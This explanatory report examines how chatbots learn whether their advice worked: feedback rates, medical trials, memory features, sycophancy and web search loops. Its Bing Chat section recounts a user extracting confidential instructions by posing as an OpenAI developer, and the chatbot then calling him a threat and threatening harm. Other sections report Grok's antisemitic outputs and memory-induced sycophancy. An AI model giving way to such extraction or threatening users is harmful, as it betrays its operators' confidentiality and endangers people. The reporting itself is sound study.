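Only about 334,000 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M had more than one user message, so if a third of those contain feedback, the share overall would be roughly one in nine. Most of this feedback doesn't report an outcome. A user who writes "That's wrong" may have run the code or only read it, and a rephrased request usually shows only that the reply missed the point. Praise was rare, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute to incentives, since users may get a better answer by correcting the model but gain nothing by thanking it.

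To see whether feedback was becoming more common, they compared these conversations with an older set from a 2019 chatbot. In 100 of the older conversations, human annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 cases of feedback, so at least 37 errors (77%) got no feedback. That is close to Potts and Sudhof's 79%, but the two figures count different things, and the older one concerns open-ended chat with a far weaker system. The older figure is useful mainly because people marked the errors, so the lack of feedback can't be an artifact of an AI judge.

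*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports much higher rates of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi labeled every user message after the first in 34 random WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. That sample is tiny, and its conversations are long. They also found feedback in 43 of 74 second messages from LMSYS, but those conversations came from a set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so they can't show how common it is. The definition of feedback is also broad. It counts "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, although the plot may have been exactly what the user first asked for.

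Liu and colleagues call this feedback a noisy training signal. One problem is that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an inappropriate request. The researchers found this when they read the requests that led to praise, which were slightly more toxic than average in both datasets. In LMSYS, some people used compliments to encourage a model to keep breaking its rules. A developer who trained on praise would reward this rule-breaking.

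Complaints were more useful, but not consistently. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint in its context or from the original request alone. They then trained two small models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised both models' scores on a test of 80 short questions, one from 6.38 to 6.86 and the other from 5.77 to 6.32. On a harder test with longer requests, it lowered both scores, one from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that complaints teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which can make its answers worse when the request is already clear. These results are about training on complaints, not about how a model responds to a complaint in the same chat.

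Feedback is also hard to find automatically. On the fully labeled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Anyone who uses a model like this to count complaints will miss most of the complaints that users do make.

### What a model can infer from silence

As an illustration, suppose a chatbot's advice fails for 200 people. If 30% of them report the failure, the chatbot receives 60 reports. If 80% of those reports are accurate, 48 are right and 12 are wrong, so the chatbot gets a correct account of only 24% of the failures.

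Assume for now that nobody reports a success. The silent users are then the 800 for whom the advice worked and 140 for whom it failed. The chance that a silent user had a failure is 140 out of 940, or 15%. Before taking the silence into account it was 20%, so silence is good news, but only slightly. In general, if *f* is the failure rate, *r* the share of failures that users report and *s* the share of successes that they report, then

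P(failure | silence) = *f*(1 − *r*) / [*f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)]

The 80% doesn't appear in the formula, because even an inaccurate report breaks the silence. The other values matter a great deal:

| Failure rate | Failures reported | Successes reported | Chance of failure, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 0% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| 50% | 30% | 0% | 41% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
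| 20% | 30% | 50% | 26% |
| 20% | 90% | 0% | 2.4% |

Silence is not evidence either way if users are as likely to report a success as a failure, and it is evidence of failure if they are more likely to report a success. Praise is rare in the LMSYS conversations, which suggests that *s* is usually small, so silence is probably weak evidence of success. It becomes strong evidence only when users report nearly all failures, as in the last row.

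A chatbot can't use most of this, however, because the model doesn't run when a user disappears. It encounters silence about its advice only when a user comes back and writes about something else. Suppose that half of the 800 successful users return with a new request, but only 28 of the 140 users who failed silently do, because disappointed people tend to give up. Among the returning users, the chance of failure is 28 out of 428, or 6.5%. Among those who disappear, it is 112 out of 512, or 22%. The silence that reaches the chatbot is therefore the kind less likely to mean failure. The company can still find the disappearances in its records.

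Even the reassuring kind depends on people noticing when something goes wrong. A user who hasn't noticed the missing photos is as likely to return as one whose photos are all there. If all 140 silent failures were like this, half of those users would return too, and 70 of the 470 returning users would have had a failure, which is 15% again. So a user moving on to the next step is decent evidence that the last step didn't fail obviously, but almost no evidence about failures that take expertise or time to detect.

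Companies also can't tell from complaint totals alone whether the advice has improved. If complaints fall from 60 to 30 per thousand users, the advice may be better, or users may have stopped bothering to complain. To find out which, the company would have to learn what happened to a sample of the users who didn't complain.

### Descriptions that leave out the important part

The best-known evidence on fidelity comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomized trial. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each of the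 1,298 UK participants worked through one or two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
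| Mentioned during the chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models alone were right about the course of action in 56.3% of cases on average, while participants using them were right in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as those participants at choosing a course of action and better at naming conditions.

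The table shows two losses. The model does worse in the second row than in the first because it has to work from what a participant typed. Results drop again in the third row because participants fail to pick up correct suggestions that were in the chat. Only the first loss concerns what users tell the model. Missing facts may not explain all of that loss, because the questions also differed. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked directly for conditions, while participants asked all sorts of questions, some as narrow as whether stress could be the cause.

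Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other 9, they never did. Thirty conversations are too few to give a precise rate, but the omissions clearly weren't rare. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

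The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now more than two years old. It tested how people describe a situation, and no participant acted on the advice and reported back. Describing a situation and reporting a result both require a layperson to pick out the facts that matter to an expert. Reporting a result may be easier because the advice can include what to watch for, such as a fever that lasts beyond three days. It may also be harder, because a patient at home has to notice the fever first, while Bean's participants had every relevant fact in writing. However, someone with a real headache has more reason to describe it fully than someone paid £2.25 to imagine one.

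*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a later trial that used real symptoms, randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked questions before giving a diagnosis, using either a standard medical list of questions or ones the model chose. A chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses counted as accurate if it included the one the user later reported receiving from a doctor. All four versions that asked questions did better than the user-led version, with accuracy 27.6% higher on average. Users therefore have much of the information they leave out, and would give it if asked.

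The trial also provides a rare figure on how many people report a real outcome. The app asked users for their diagnosis after the chat, and asked again two weeks later if they hadn't yet seen a doctor. Researchers could link only 1,228 of the 13,917, or 9%, to a diagnosis. Many of the others probably never saw a doctor and had nothing to report, so the figure doesn't measure coverage, but it does show how little may come back even when an app asks twice. Breda and colleagues add that some reported diagnoses may have been outdated, misremembered or wrong. This is the third kind of loss, and it has the least data.

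### Whether models ask for what is missing

Breda's versions asked questions because their instructions told them to. Without such instructions, the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 rarely did. Shaikh and colleagues used a model to label messages from WildChat, from Microsoft's Bing Chat, and from MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, and their users did so in 6%. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also did so in only 2% of their messages, so the gap mostly reflects the difference between asking for help and giving it, although the paper describes it as language models clarifying three times less often than humans.

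The gap was larger for follow-ups, which are messages that build on the last one and ask for something more. Chatbot users made 15.6 times as many of these as the chatbots did, while MultiWOZ users made 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. In 45% of their messages, the chatbots gave more than the user had asked for. Covering several possibilities at once can save the user a question, but the model doesn't learn which one applies.

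Shaikh and colleagues then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 real opening requests. Some need a clarifying question, some need a follow-up, and some need only an answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, averaged 23%, below the 33% that random choice would give. They answered nearly everything, which was right for 96% of the requests that needed only an answer, but they asked appropriately in only 2% of the rest. The answer key is open to doubt because it relies on a trained model's predictions of what users would do next, and those predictions were only modestly better than chance overall, although the researchers kept only requests where the prediction had been correct and confident. When the same kind of prediction triggered an instruction to ask, a small Llama model rose to 54%, so it was able to ask appropriately but usually didn't without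 the instruction.

Newer models seem to ask more clarifying questions, though the measurements are rough. In Potts and Sudhof's rerun, the share of replies tagged as answering without clarifying fell from 39.5% to 21.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the AI annotators agreed poorly on that tag. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and gave the rest to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A good reply would ask for the missing part or at least express doubt. AI judges credited 66% to 84% of a sample of 50 replies with doing so, depending on the judge, while the stricter of two independent doctors credited 52%. Most of the cut messages in the sample broke off mid-word, a strong hint of missing information that a model wouldn't get from a patient who leaves out an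 allergy. About two fifths of the cut messages could still be answered, though, so a confident reply wasn't always a mistake.

Asking questions also helps little if the model asks about the wrong things. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares how well 16 models take a patient's history. Those that asked few questions, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to settle on a diagnosis or treatment too early. But Qwen3-Max asked 20 questions on average and still scored only 61%. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which uses simulated patients based on health records, most models omitted the patient's past medical history more often than anything else, at rates of 62% or more. The models also tended to accept vague answers without following up. This would matter just as much when users report results, since they are likely to give replies such as "a bit better, I think".

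Users can also cut a chatbot's questions short. In one case from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a simulated patient asked GPT-6 Sol to keep the conversation focused. The model complied and did not collect the full medical history, and the patient had no way of knowing which of the skipped details mattered. *PersonaChatBench* suggests briefly explaining why a question matters and then asking only a few questions.

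Sometimes the user has already given the missing fact in a different chat. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) covers 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South. Its researchers scored each reply once on its own and once against what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in five conversations was high-risk when scored on its own, and taking the earlier conversations into account raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points.

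## How memory carries results into later conversations

Advice often takes longer to try than a chat lasts. Someone who tests an exercise for two weeks will probably report the result in a new conversation. The context is then (*m*, *u*), where *u* is the new message and *m* is whatever the product's memory adds. The model's old answer is in the context only if *m* contains it.

### What the products store

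ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, kept a list of short facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of the feature's successor, explains that ChatGPT saved these facts only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. It could easily miss a result that someone mentioned in passing. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past chats and saves memories without being asked. Since June 2026 a more capable version has maintained a broad summary of the user's circumstances. Some users can still switch back to the list.

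According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat, so the next conversation can use them immediately. An older version, which some Enterprise customers still have, updates a single summary every 24 hours. On paid plans, users can also ask Claude to search their past chats. When the software developer Simon Willison examined this feature in September 2025, Claude had one tool for searching by content and another for fetching recent chats, with date filters. Both returned material from the chats rather than from a summary.

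Gemini uses the chats in a user's account history to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalized insights". Users can also enter facts for it to keep. Google deletes the chat history after 18 months unless the user chooses another period.

The model can use stored information only if the software adds it to the context. A short summary can go into every new context, but years of chats won't fit, so the software has to select which ones to include. It can look for chats that share words with the new message, or convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and look for similar lists. OpenAI says ChatGPT searches a user's history only when past context is likely to improve the answer.

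ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let people switch memory off. ChatGPT and Claude also let people read and correct what they remember, although OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary leaves things out and that the sources listed under a reply may be incomplete. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT or Claude made from it, so a mistaken report can stay in memory after the chat is gone. Gemini users stop the system from drawing on a chat by deleting it.

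If a user turns memory off for a while, Claude never adds conversations from that period to its memory, while ChatGPT may later create memories from any that are still in the chat history. Neither ChatGPT's temporary chats nor Claude's incognito chats create memories, so a result that someone reports there doesn't carry over into later conversations.

### The same heel, two weeks later

Suppose a runner asks a chatbot about heel pain that is worst in the morning. The chatbot suggests stretching the calf three times a day with the knee straight, and not running for two weeks. Two weeks later the runner opens a new chat to ask about shoes and adds, "the stretches didn't do much." To connect this remark with its own advice, the model needs four things in its context:

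- the advice, in enough detail to tell a straight knee from a bent one
- the fact that the chatbot gave it, and not a physiotherapist
- the date
- what the runner actually did, which only the runner can supply

A chatbot may not save the details it needs to connect a later result to its advice. By default, Claude doesn't store health topics in memory. The first time it declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user allow such topics, but the change doesn't apply to anything said earlier. A runner on a paid plan could still ask Claude to search for the old chat, which contains the full advice. Gemini's memory may use sensitive information from past chats. If the runner had asked about a job application instead, Claude's default settings would have been less of an obstacle, since they allow memories about a user's work and projects.

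A system can also save what the user said without the advice it gave. Memory features mostly collect facts about the user, so the entry may just read "runner, has heel pain". Embrace the Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a security researcher's analysis from 2025, found that ChatGPT placed material from about 40 recent chats in a new context. But as Willison reported that year, this material included the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The model would have had the runner's question without its own answer. It could guess the answer, because a model tends to give similar advice when asked the same thing twice, but it couldn't recover the detail about the knee. The guess would also be worse if OpenAI had replaced the model in the meantime. The design may well have changed since then.

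Then the software has to find the entry. The runner's new message is mainly about shoes, and a search for shoes may not bring up a chat about calf stretches. A user who writes "the calf stretches you suggested on the 3rd didn't help my heel" makes the search much easier.

Dates are another weak point. A model has no sense of elapsed time between chats, so it can't tell from an undated entry like "is doing calf stretches" whether the runner has been stretching for two days or two months. OpenAI's newer system revises entries as time passes. In the company's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. If the user canceled the trip and never told ChatGPT, the revised entry is false. The same kind of revision could turn a plan to stretch for two weeks into a record that the runner did so, even if he or she gave up after three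 days.

Even after a result is linked to the advice, the memory system has to store both. If "heel no better" replaces "doing calf stretches", the model may recommend the stretches again in the spring.

Memory could also raise coverage. If a chatbot's old advice is in its context, it can ask how things went, and some people who would never have reported back will answer. But it can only ask once they start a new conversation. Khemani (2026) argued in *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* that a personal assistant needs both stored facts and ways to learn what changed outside the chat.

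### Tests of long-term memory

*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes LongMemEval and LoCoMo as the two most widely used public benchmarks for memory. LongMemEval asks 500 questions about earlier sessions between a user and an assistant. One of its six question types tests recall of something the assistant said, which the heel example requires. Others cover dates and facts that have changed. LoCoMo asks 1,540 questions about very long conversations. Both benchmarks grade the final answer.

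Neither LongMemEval nor LoCoMo covers anything close to a year of advice and results. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out that changes to a fact in LongMemEval span at most two sessions. *Chronos* (2026) relays complaints that most LoCoMo sessions fit inside a modern context window and that the dataset doesn't test updated facts. *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory System with “Dreaming” Architecture to Cut Stale Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's score on OpenAI's internal test of factual recall rose from 67.9% with the 2025 memory system to 82.8% with the 2026 one.

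Recalling a memory is easier than noticing that it no longer holds. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether systems notice this when the user never says so. In one example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg, so a good assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The researchers built 400 such scenarios, hid the two relevant sessions among unrelated ones, and asked three questions about each. The first was a direct question about whether the old fact was still true. The second was a request that presupposed the old fact, such as one for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third was a request for help that depended on the new fact but mentioned neither fact.

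| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Neither fact mentioned | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 80.5% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shortened history | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

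(The three middle columns average the study's two kinds of scenario. The full history didn't fit into GPT-4o-mini's context, so the researchers removed some of the unrelated sessions and kept the two relevant ones.)

The first two models failed even though they had both sessions in their context. LightMem, a memory system from other researchers, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that took the old fact for granted, but the answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. When the new session arrived, LightMem often found the matching old entry, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating. When CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, saves new information, it determines which older entries that information invalidates. This helped a great deal when a question assumed the old fact, but less with ordinary requests, where Gemini did better with no memory system.

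Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one example, a user who was settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot after relentless dry heat drove it indoors. The system is expected to conclude that the user has moved, but the user might be on vacation. Google and OpenAI have also released stronger models since. Still, the weakness with assumptions matters for reported results because people usually build their beliefs into their questions. If a runner asks how to progress "now that the stretches are working," the model may overlook an earlier entry saying they weren't.

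Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, studied what memory puts into the context before the model writes anything. They tested facts that change, such as the time of a regular meeting. When the system treated every statement as a separate entry, 70.3% of contexts contained an outdated value, usually next to the current one. No contexts contained outdated values when the system recognized each revision as a new value of the same fact and retired the old one.

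That recognition is hard. When the researchers deliberately made the system miss 20% of the revisions, outdated values appeared in 37% of contexts. When they made it wrongly merge different facts at the same rate, the current value disappeared for 22.5% of the questions. On LongMemEval's more natural conversations, language models matched at most 6.2% of revisions to the entries they revised.

The order in which results arrive also matters, because the system kept whichever value arrived last, even if it described an earlier state. When revisions to 30% of the facts arrived out of order, the share of contexts with the right value and no errors fell by 13 percentage points. Sorting by the stated time reversed the loss. People often report results out of order ("the second batch was fine, but the first one never rose"), so a system that drops the dates can record the wrong batch as the latest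 result.

Retiring old values also works better for meeting times than for advice. Deng and Sinchaisri's reference system keeps a retired value as history but removes it from the search index. That is fine for last month's meeting time, but if the retired entry is advice that failed, a later search can't find it, and the model has no warning against repeating it.

### When a user's opinion becomes a memory

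A user's report mixes what happened with what the user thinks caused it. A runner who says "The stretches made my heel worse" might be right, or might have gone back to running too soon. The chatbot can mention the second possibility in the original chat, but the memory system may save only the runner's claim, so the next chat starts without the objection.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured what this does to later answers. They wrote conversations in which a simulated user expresses a plausible misconception, then asked a model a question that the misconception would lead it to get wrong. The model received either the full conversation or only what one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it. These systems are products for developers, not the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers measured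 sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, as the share of questions that a model answered correctly without any history but switched to the user's wrong answer when given the history.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

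The effect was small in absolute terms on factual questions but very large on moral dilemmas, perhaps because a stored value reads like a preference the assistant should respect. Most people agree on the answers to these dilemmas, so the models weren't just deferring on matters of taste.

In further tests, Mem0's rate on the moral dilemmas was almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the misconception (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%). With Zep, the assistant's objections lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. These results suggest that the systems kept a correction best when the user stated it. The wording that introduced the memories to the model also accounted for part of the effect.

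Stored beliefs can also help. When the user had been right and the model wrong, memory led the model to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of the moral dilemmas, depending on the system. Memory shifts a model's answers toward whatever is stored, so an accurate report of a result should improve later advice about as readily as a mistaken one damages it. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by having the system also process the assistant's messages, and by summarizing the conversation instead of extracting snippets. Including the assistant's messages could also help with the runner's heel, because those messages contain the advice.

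Evidence from real users is more mixed. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 people, mostly American students, use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without a memory profile built from each person's chats, and used another model to judge whether the replies were too agreeable. With the profile, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but didn't change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. *OP-Bench* (2026) also found more deferential language in replies written with memory, but the model was prompted to act as the user's friend, which may have caused some of the deference.

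### Training on everyone's conversations

Memory helps one user, often from the next chat onward. Training on logged conversations can change the answers everyone gets, but only once the company releases a model trained on them. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Google has people review a subset of Gemini chats, rate the answers and suggest better ones. Neither company promises to use a given report by a certain date, and a report that arrives after data collection for one model has closed must wait for a later model. Training also averages over users. If the stretches help 70 runners in 100, a model trained on accurate reports from all of them could learn that the stretches usually work, but not that this runner is one of the 30 they didn't help. Results reported in a separate chat are especially easy to lose. Google disconnects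 chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so a reviewer who reads "the stretches didn't do much" may be unable to find out which stretches the chatbot recommended.

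## Results found on the web or in connected accounts

A chatbot that can search the web or read the user's email can also find results that nobody reported to it, whereas pasted errors and saved memories depend on the user telling it something.

Suppose a hiker asks a chatbot for a weekend route, and it suggests a path over a footbridge that a flood has washed away. The hiker has to turn back and later complains on a hiking forum. A month later, someone else asks about the same valley, and the chatbot's web search finds the forum post. Learning about a result this way takes five steps: the advice has an effect, someone describes the effect online, a search engine indexes the page, a later search retrieves it, and the model recognizes that the page concerns its own advice.

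### From an effect to a search result

The first step takes as long as the advice takes to work or fail, and if nobody notices the outcome, there is nothing to find. Most results that people notice stop at the second step. Few people write publicly about a script that worked, and those who do tend to pick unusual cases, so the published results are few and unrepresentative.

A search engine can return a page only after its crawler, a program that fetches pages, has visited it. Google tells site owners that this can take from a few days to a few weeks, and that requesting a visit doesn't guarantee the page will be included immediately. *What Happens When You Launch a Website Without Google or Bing?* describes a new site that Yesilyurt announced through IndexNow, a service for notifying search engines. After three days, none of its pages were indexed. Google later indexed three pages, and ChatGPT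 showed three from the site, with descriptions that matched Google's.

Information posted on the web can also reach chatbots in less than a day. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article on his own little-visited site that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, based on a contest he had invented. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Claude did not repeat it as fact, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Later that month, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quoted a reply in which xAI's chatbot Grok called the article a deliberate fake. The correction had therefore reached a chatbot too, but a chatbot that learns results from the web can evidently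 also learn results that never happened.

Marketing firms have measured how long AI platforms typically take to pick up new information from the web. Known & Cited's *AI cites you in 6.81 days, if everything else is already working* found that ChatGPT or Claude cited half of about 900 new marketing pages within seven days and 90% within 37. The newsletter Ephemeral objected that a quick citation may only mean that the test prompts already covered the page's subject. The delays may also differ for pages without a marketing team behind them, such as a hiker's forum post. The agency Seer Interactive found that some AI platforms picked up changed facts within hours and others in one to two days, while two had not done so after 52 days.

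Even when a search retrieves the page, the model may see very little of it. Resoneo (2026) captured more than 1,200 ChatGPT answers in July and found that the system opened the page itself in just over one case in 80. In the other cases, the model had about three lines of text. According to Ahrefs' *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)*, each search result comes with a title, an address and sometimes a short extract. Three lines from the hiker's post could easily describe the parking without mentioning the bridge.

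The results a chatbot finds also depend on which pages it uses. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that, across 651 queries between June and September, ChatGPT cited an average of 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini cited 10.1. Of ChatGPT's citations, 64% were to brands' own websites, where an unhappy customer's account is unlikely to appear.

The final step, recognition, takes no extra time but often fails. The original conversation usually isn't in the context, and the hiker may have written only "a route I found online". The model can still learn that the bridge is gone, which is what the next hiker needs, but not that its own advice sent someone there. It therefore has no reason to check for other errors in its advice about that valley. Recognition is much easier when the page names the chatbot, as it did in the two best-documented cases.

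### Bing Chat and Marvin von Hagen

In early February 2023, Microsoft gave a small group of users access to Bing Chat, a chatbot that could search the web. One of them, a student from Germany named Marvin von Hagen, told it that he was a developer at OpenAI and asked it to print "the full Sydney document" (Sydney was the chatbot's internal codename). It printed what appeared to be its instructions from Microsoft. According to *Sydney (Microsoft)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, von Hagen posted them on Twitter on February 9, but another user had obtained them before him.

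Five days later, von Hagen asked Bing Chat what it knew about him, as TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* recounts. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduced one version of the exchange. Von Hagen also asked for the chatbot's honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules from his manipulation mattered more than not harming him. Bing Chat ran separate searches for his name and "Bing Chat", then described his studies, gave his follower count and said he had recently tweeted about "my document". It called him a potential threat to its "integrity and safety". It said its rules mattered more than not harming him, but that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first".

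TIME quotes a milder reply, apparently from another attempt, that also calls him a potential threat. In an exchange described by BGR, Bing Chat dated the document to 2022 instead of 2023 and said, apparently incorrectly, that the weakness he had exploited no longer existed.

This is a clear example of the whole route working. Text that a chatbot wrote in one conversation became public, and within five days a search brought news of it into another conversation, where the model connected the news with itself. Five days is an upper limit on the delay, since von Hagen might have got the same reply if he had asked sooner.

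The posts were easy to recognize, however, because they named Bing Chat and the model's instructions gave it the same name. The hostility is also less surprising given the question, which cast von Hagen as someone trying to manipulate the chatbot's rules and asked it to choose between them and him. The leaked instructions called those rules "confidential and permanent", and the reply used the same words. It is hard to say how much the search results added.

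There is also no sign that Bing Chat improved. The search results affected only that conversation, so they did not protect it from later users who claimed to be developers.

### Grok's surname

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler on the social network X, as PolitiFact documents. It also called itself "MechaHitler", which became a meme. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the next day. That weekend, Grok 4 Heavy, the version for $300-a-month subscribers, answered "Hitler" when users asked for its surname, The Verge reported in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*.

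xAI gave its explanation on July 15, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Grok 4 has no surname, so when someone asked for one it searched the internet, and its searches picked up the viral meme. The Decoder (2025) reported the same account. The statement also described a related habit. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has none and looked up what xAI or Musk had said.

Grok sometimes looked up its own past statements. A screenshot published by Willison shows it searching X for its own posts about Israel and Palestine, finding no recent ones, and then searching the web for Grok's stance.

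If xAI's explanation is right, the feedback made matters worse. The meme and the headlines existed because the original posts were outrageous, and a person reading them would conclude that Grok had made a terrible mistake. Grok 4 instead treated them as the answer to a factual question about its name. Engineers call this positive feedback, in which an output leads to more of itself. Grok 4 was also a newer model than the one that wrote the posts, and it adopted its predecessor's words because the two shared a name.

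xAI's staff made the correction by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software adds to each conversation. They told Grok that outside sources about its own identity, behavior or preferences "cannot be trusted" and to avoid searching for them. They later added "even when asked". The change stopped Grok from using outside sources for questions about itself, but not for other questions.

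Both cases began with chatbot output strange enough to attract the press, and neither involved someone following advice and reporting how it went. The press won't cover a small error like a slightly wrong hiking route.

### AI-written pages as evidence

A model that doesn't recognize its own text can mistake it for outside support. Suppose a chatbot says that vinegar removes a certain stain, and someone turns the answer into a blog article without trying it. When the chatbot later finds the article in a search, the article seems to confirm the advice, but it contains no evidence of whether the vinegar worked.

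The error grows with each copy of its own answer that the chatbot counts as independent evidence. Suppose the chatbot starts with even odds on whether vinegar works, and an independent page is three times as likely to recommend vinegar if it works as if it doesn't. Three such pages raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. If all three pages are rewrites of the chatbot's own answer, the probability should stay at 50%.

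Chatbots already cite a good deal of AI-written text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots with web search 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran an AI-text detector on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect. About 16% of these pages appeared to be AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Allaham and Diakopoulos treat the overall figure as a lower bound because the detector missed 31% of a sample of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

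In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) report a much higher rate for ChatGPT, 38.9% of its references in January and 42.7% in June. They work for a marketing company, and most of their questions asked for the best products, places or services, the topics marketers publish the most about. They also counted pages that were only partly AI-written. On more general questions, their rates were 20.6% and 27.5%. Neither study shows how many of the pages a chatbot cites were written by that same chatbot.

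Search systems may also rank AI-written text too highly. Many now use neural retrievers, which search by meaning rather than by keyword. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which such retrievers ranked AI-written passages above human-written ones with a similar meaning. It attributes this to training, which teaches retrievers to treat surface features of a text as signs of relevance.

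*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) also attributes the bias toward AI-written text to training. Xion and Nejdl tested retrievers on matched human and AI versions of the same texts. Retrievers that hadn't been trained on examples of relevant results showed no uniform preference. Training them on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search questions, consistently moved AI-written text up the rankings, and training them on AI-written text produced a pronounced bias toward it. Developers could therefore reduce the problem by changing the training.

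Going back to keyword search would be a poor fix. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that keyword systems have no consistent preference for human-written or LLM-generated text. But in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) added deliberately harmful pages, and a standard keyword method let through about 19% of the harmful content. Rankers based on language models blocked more of it.

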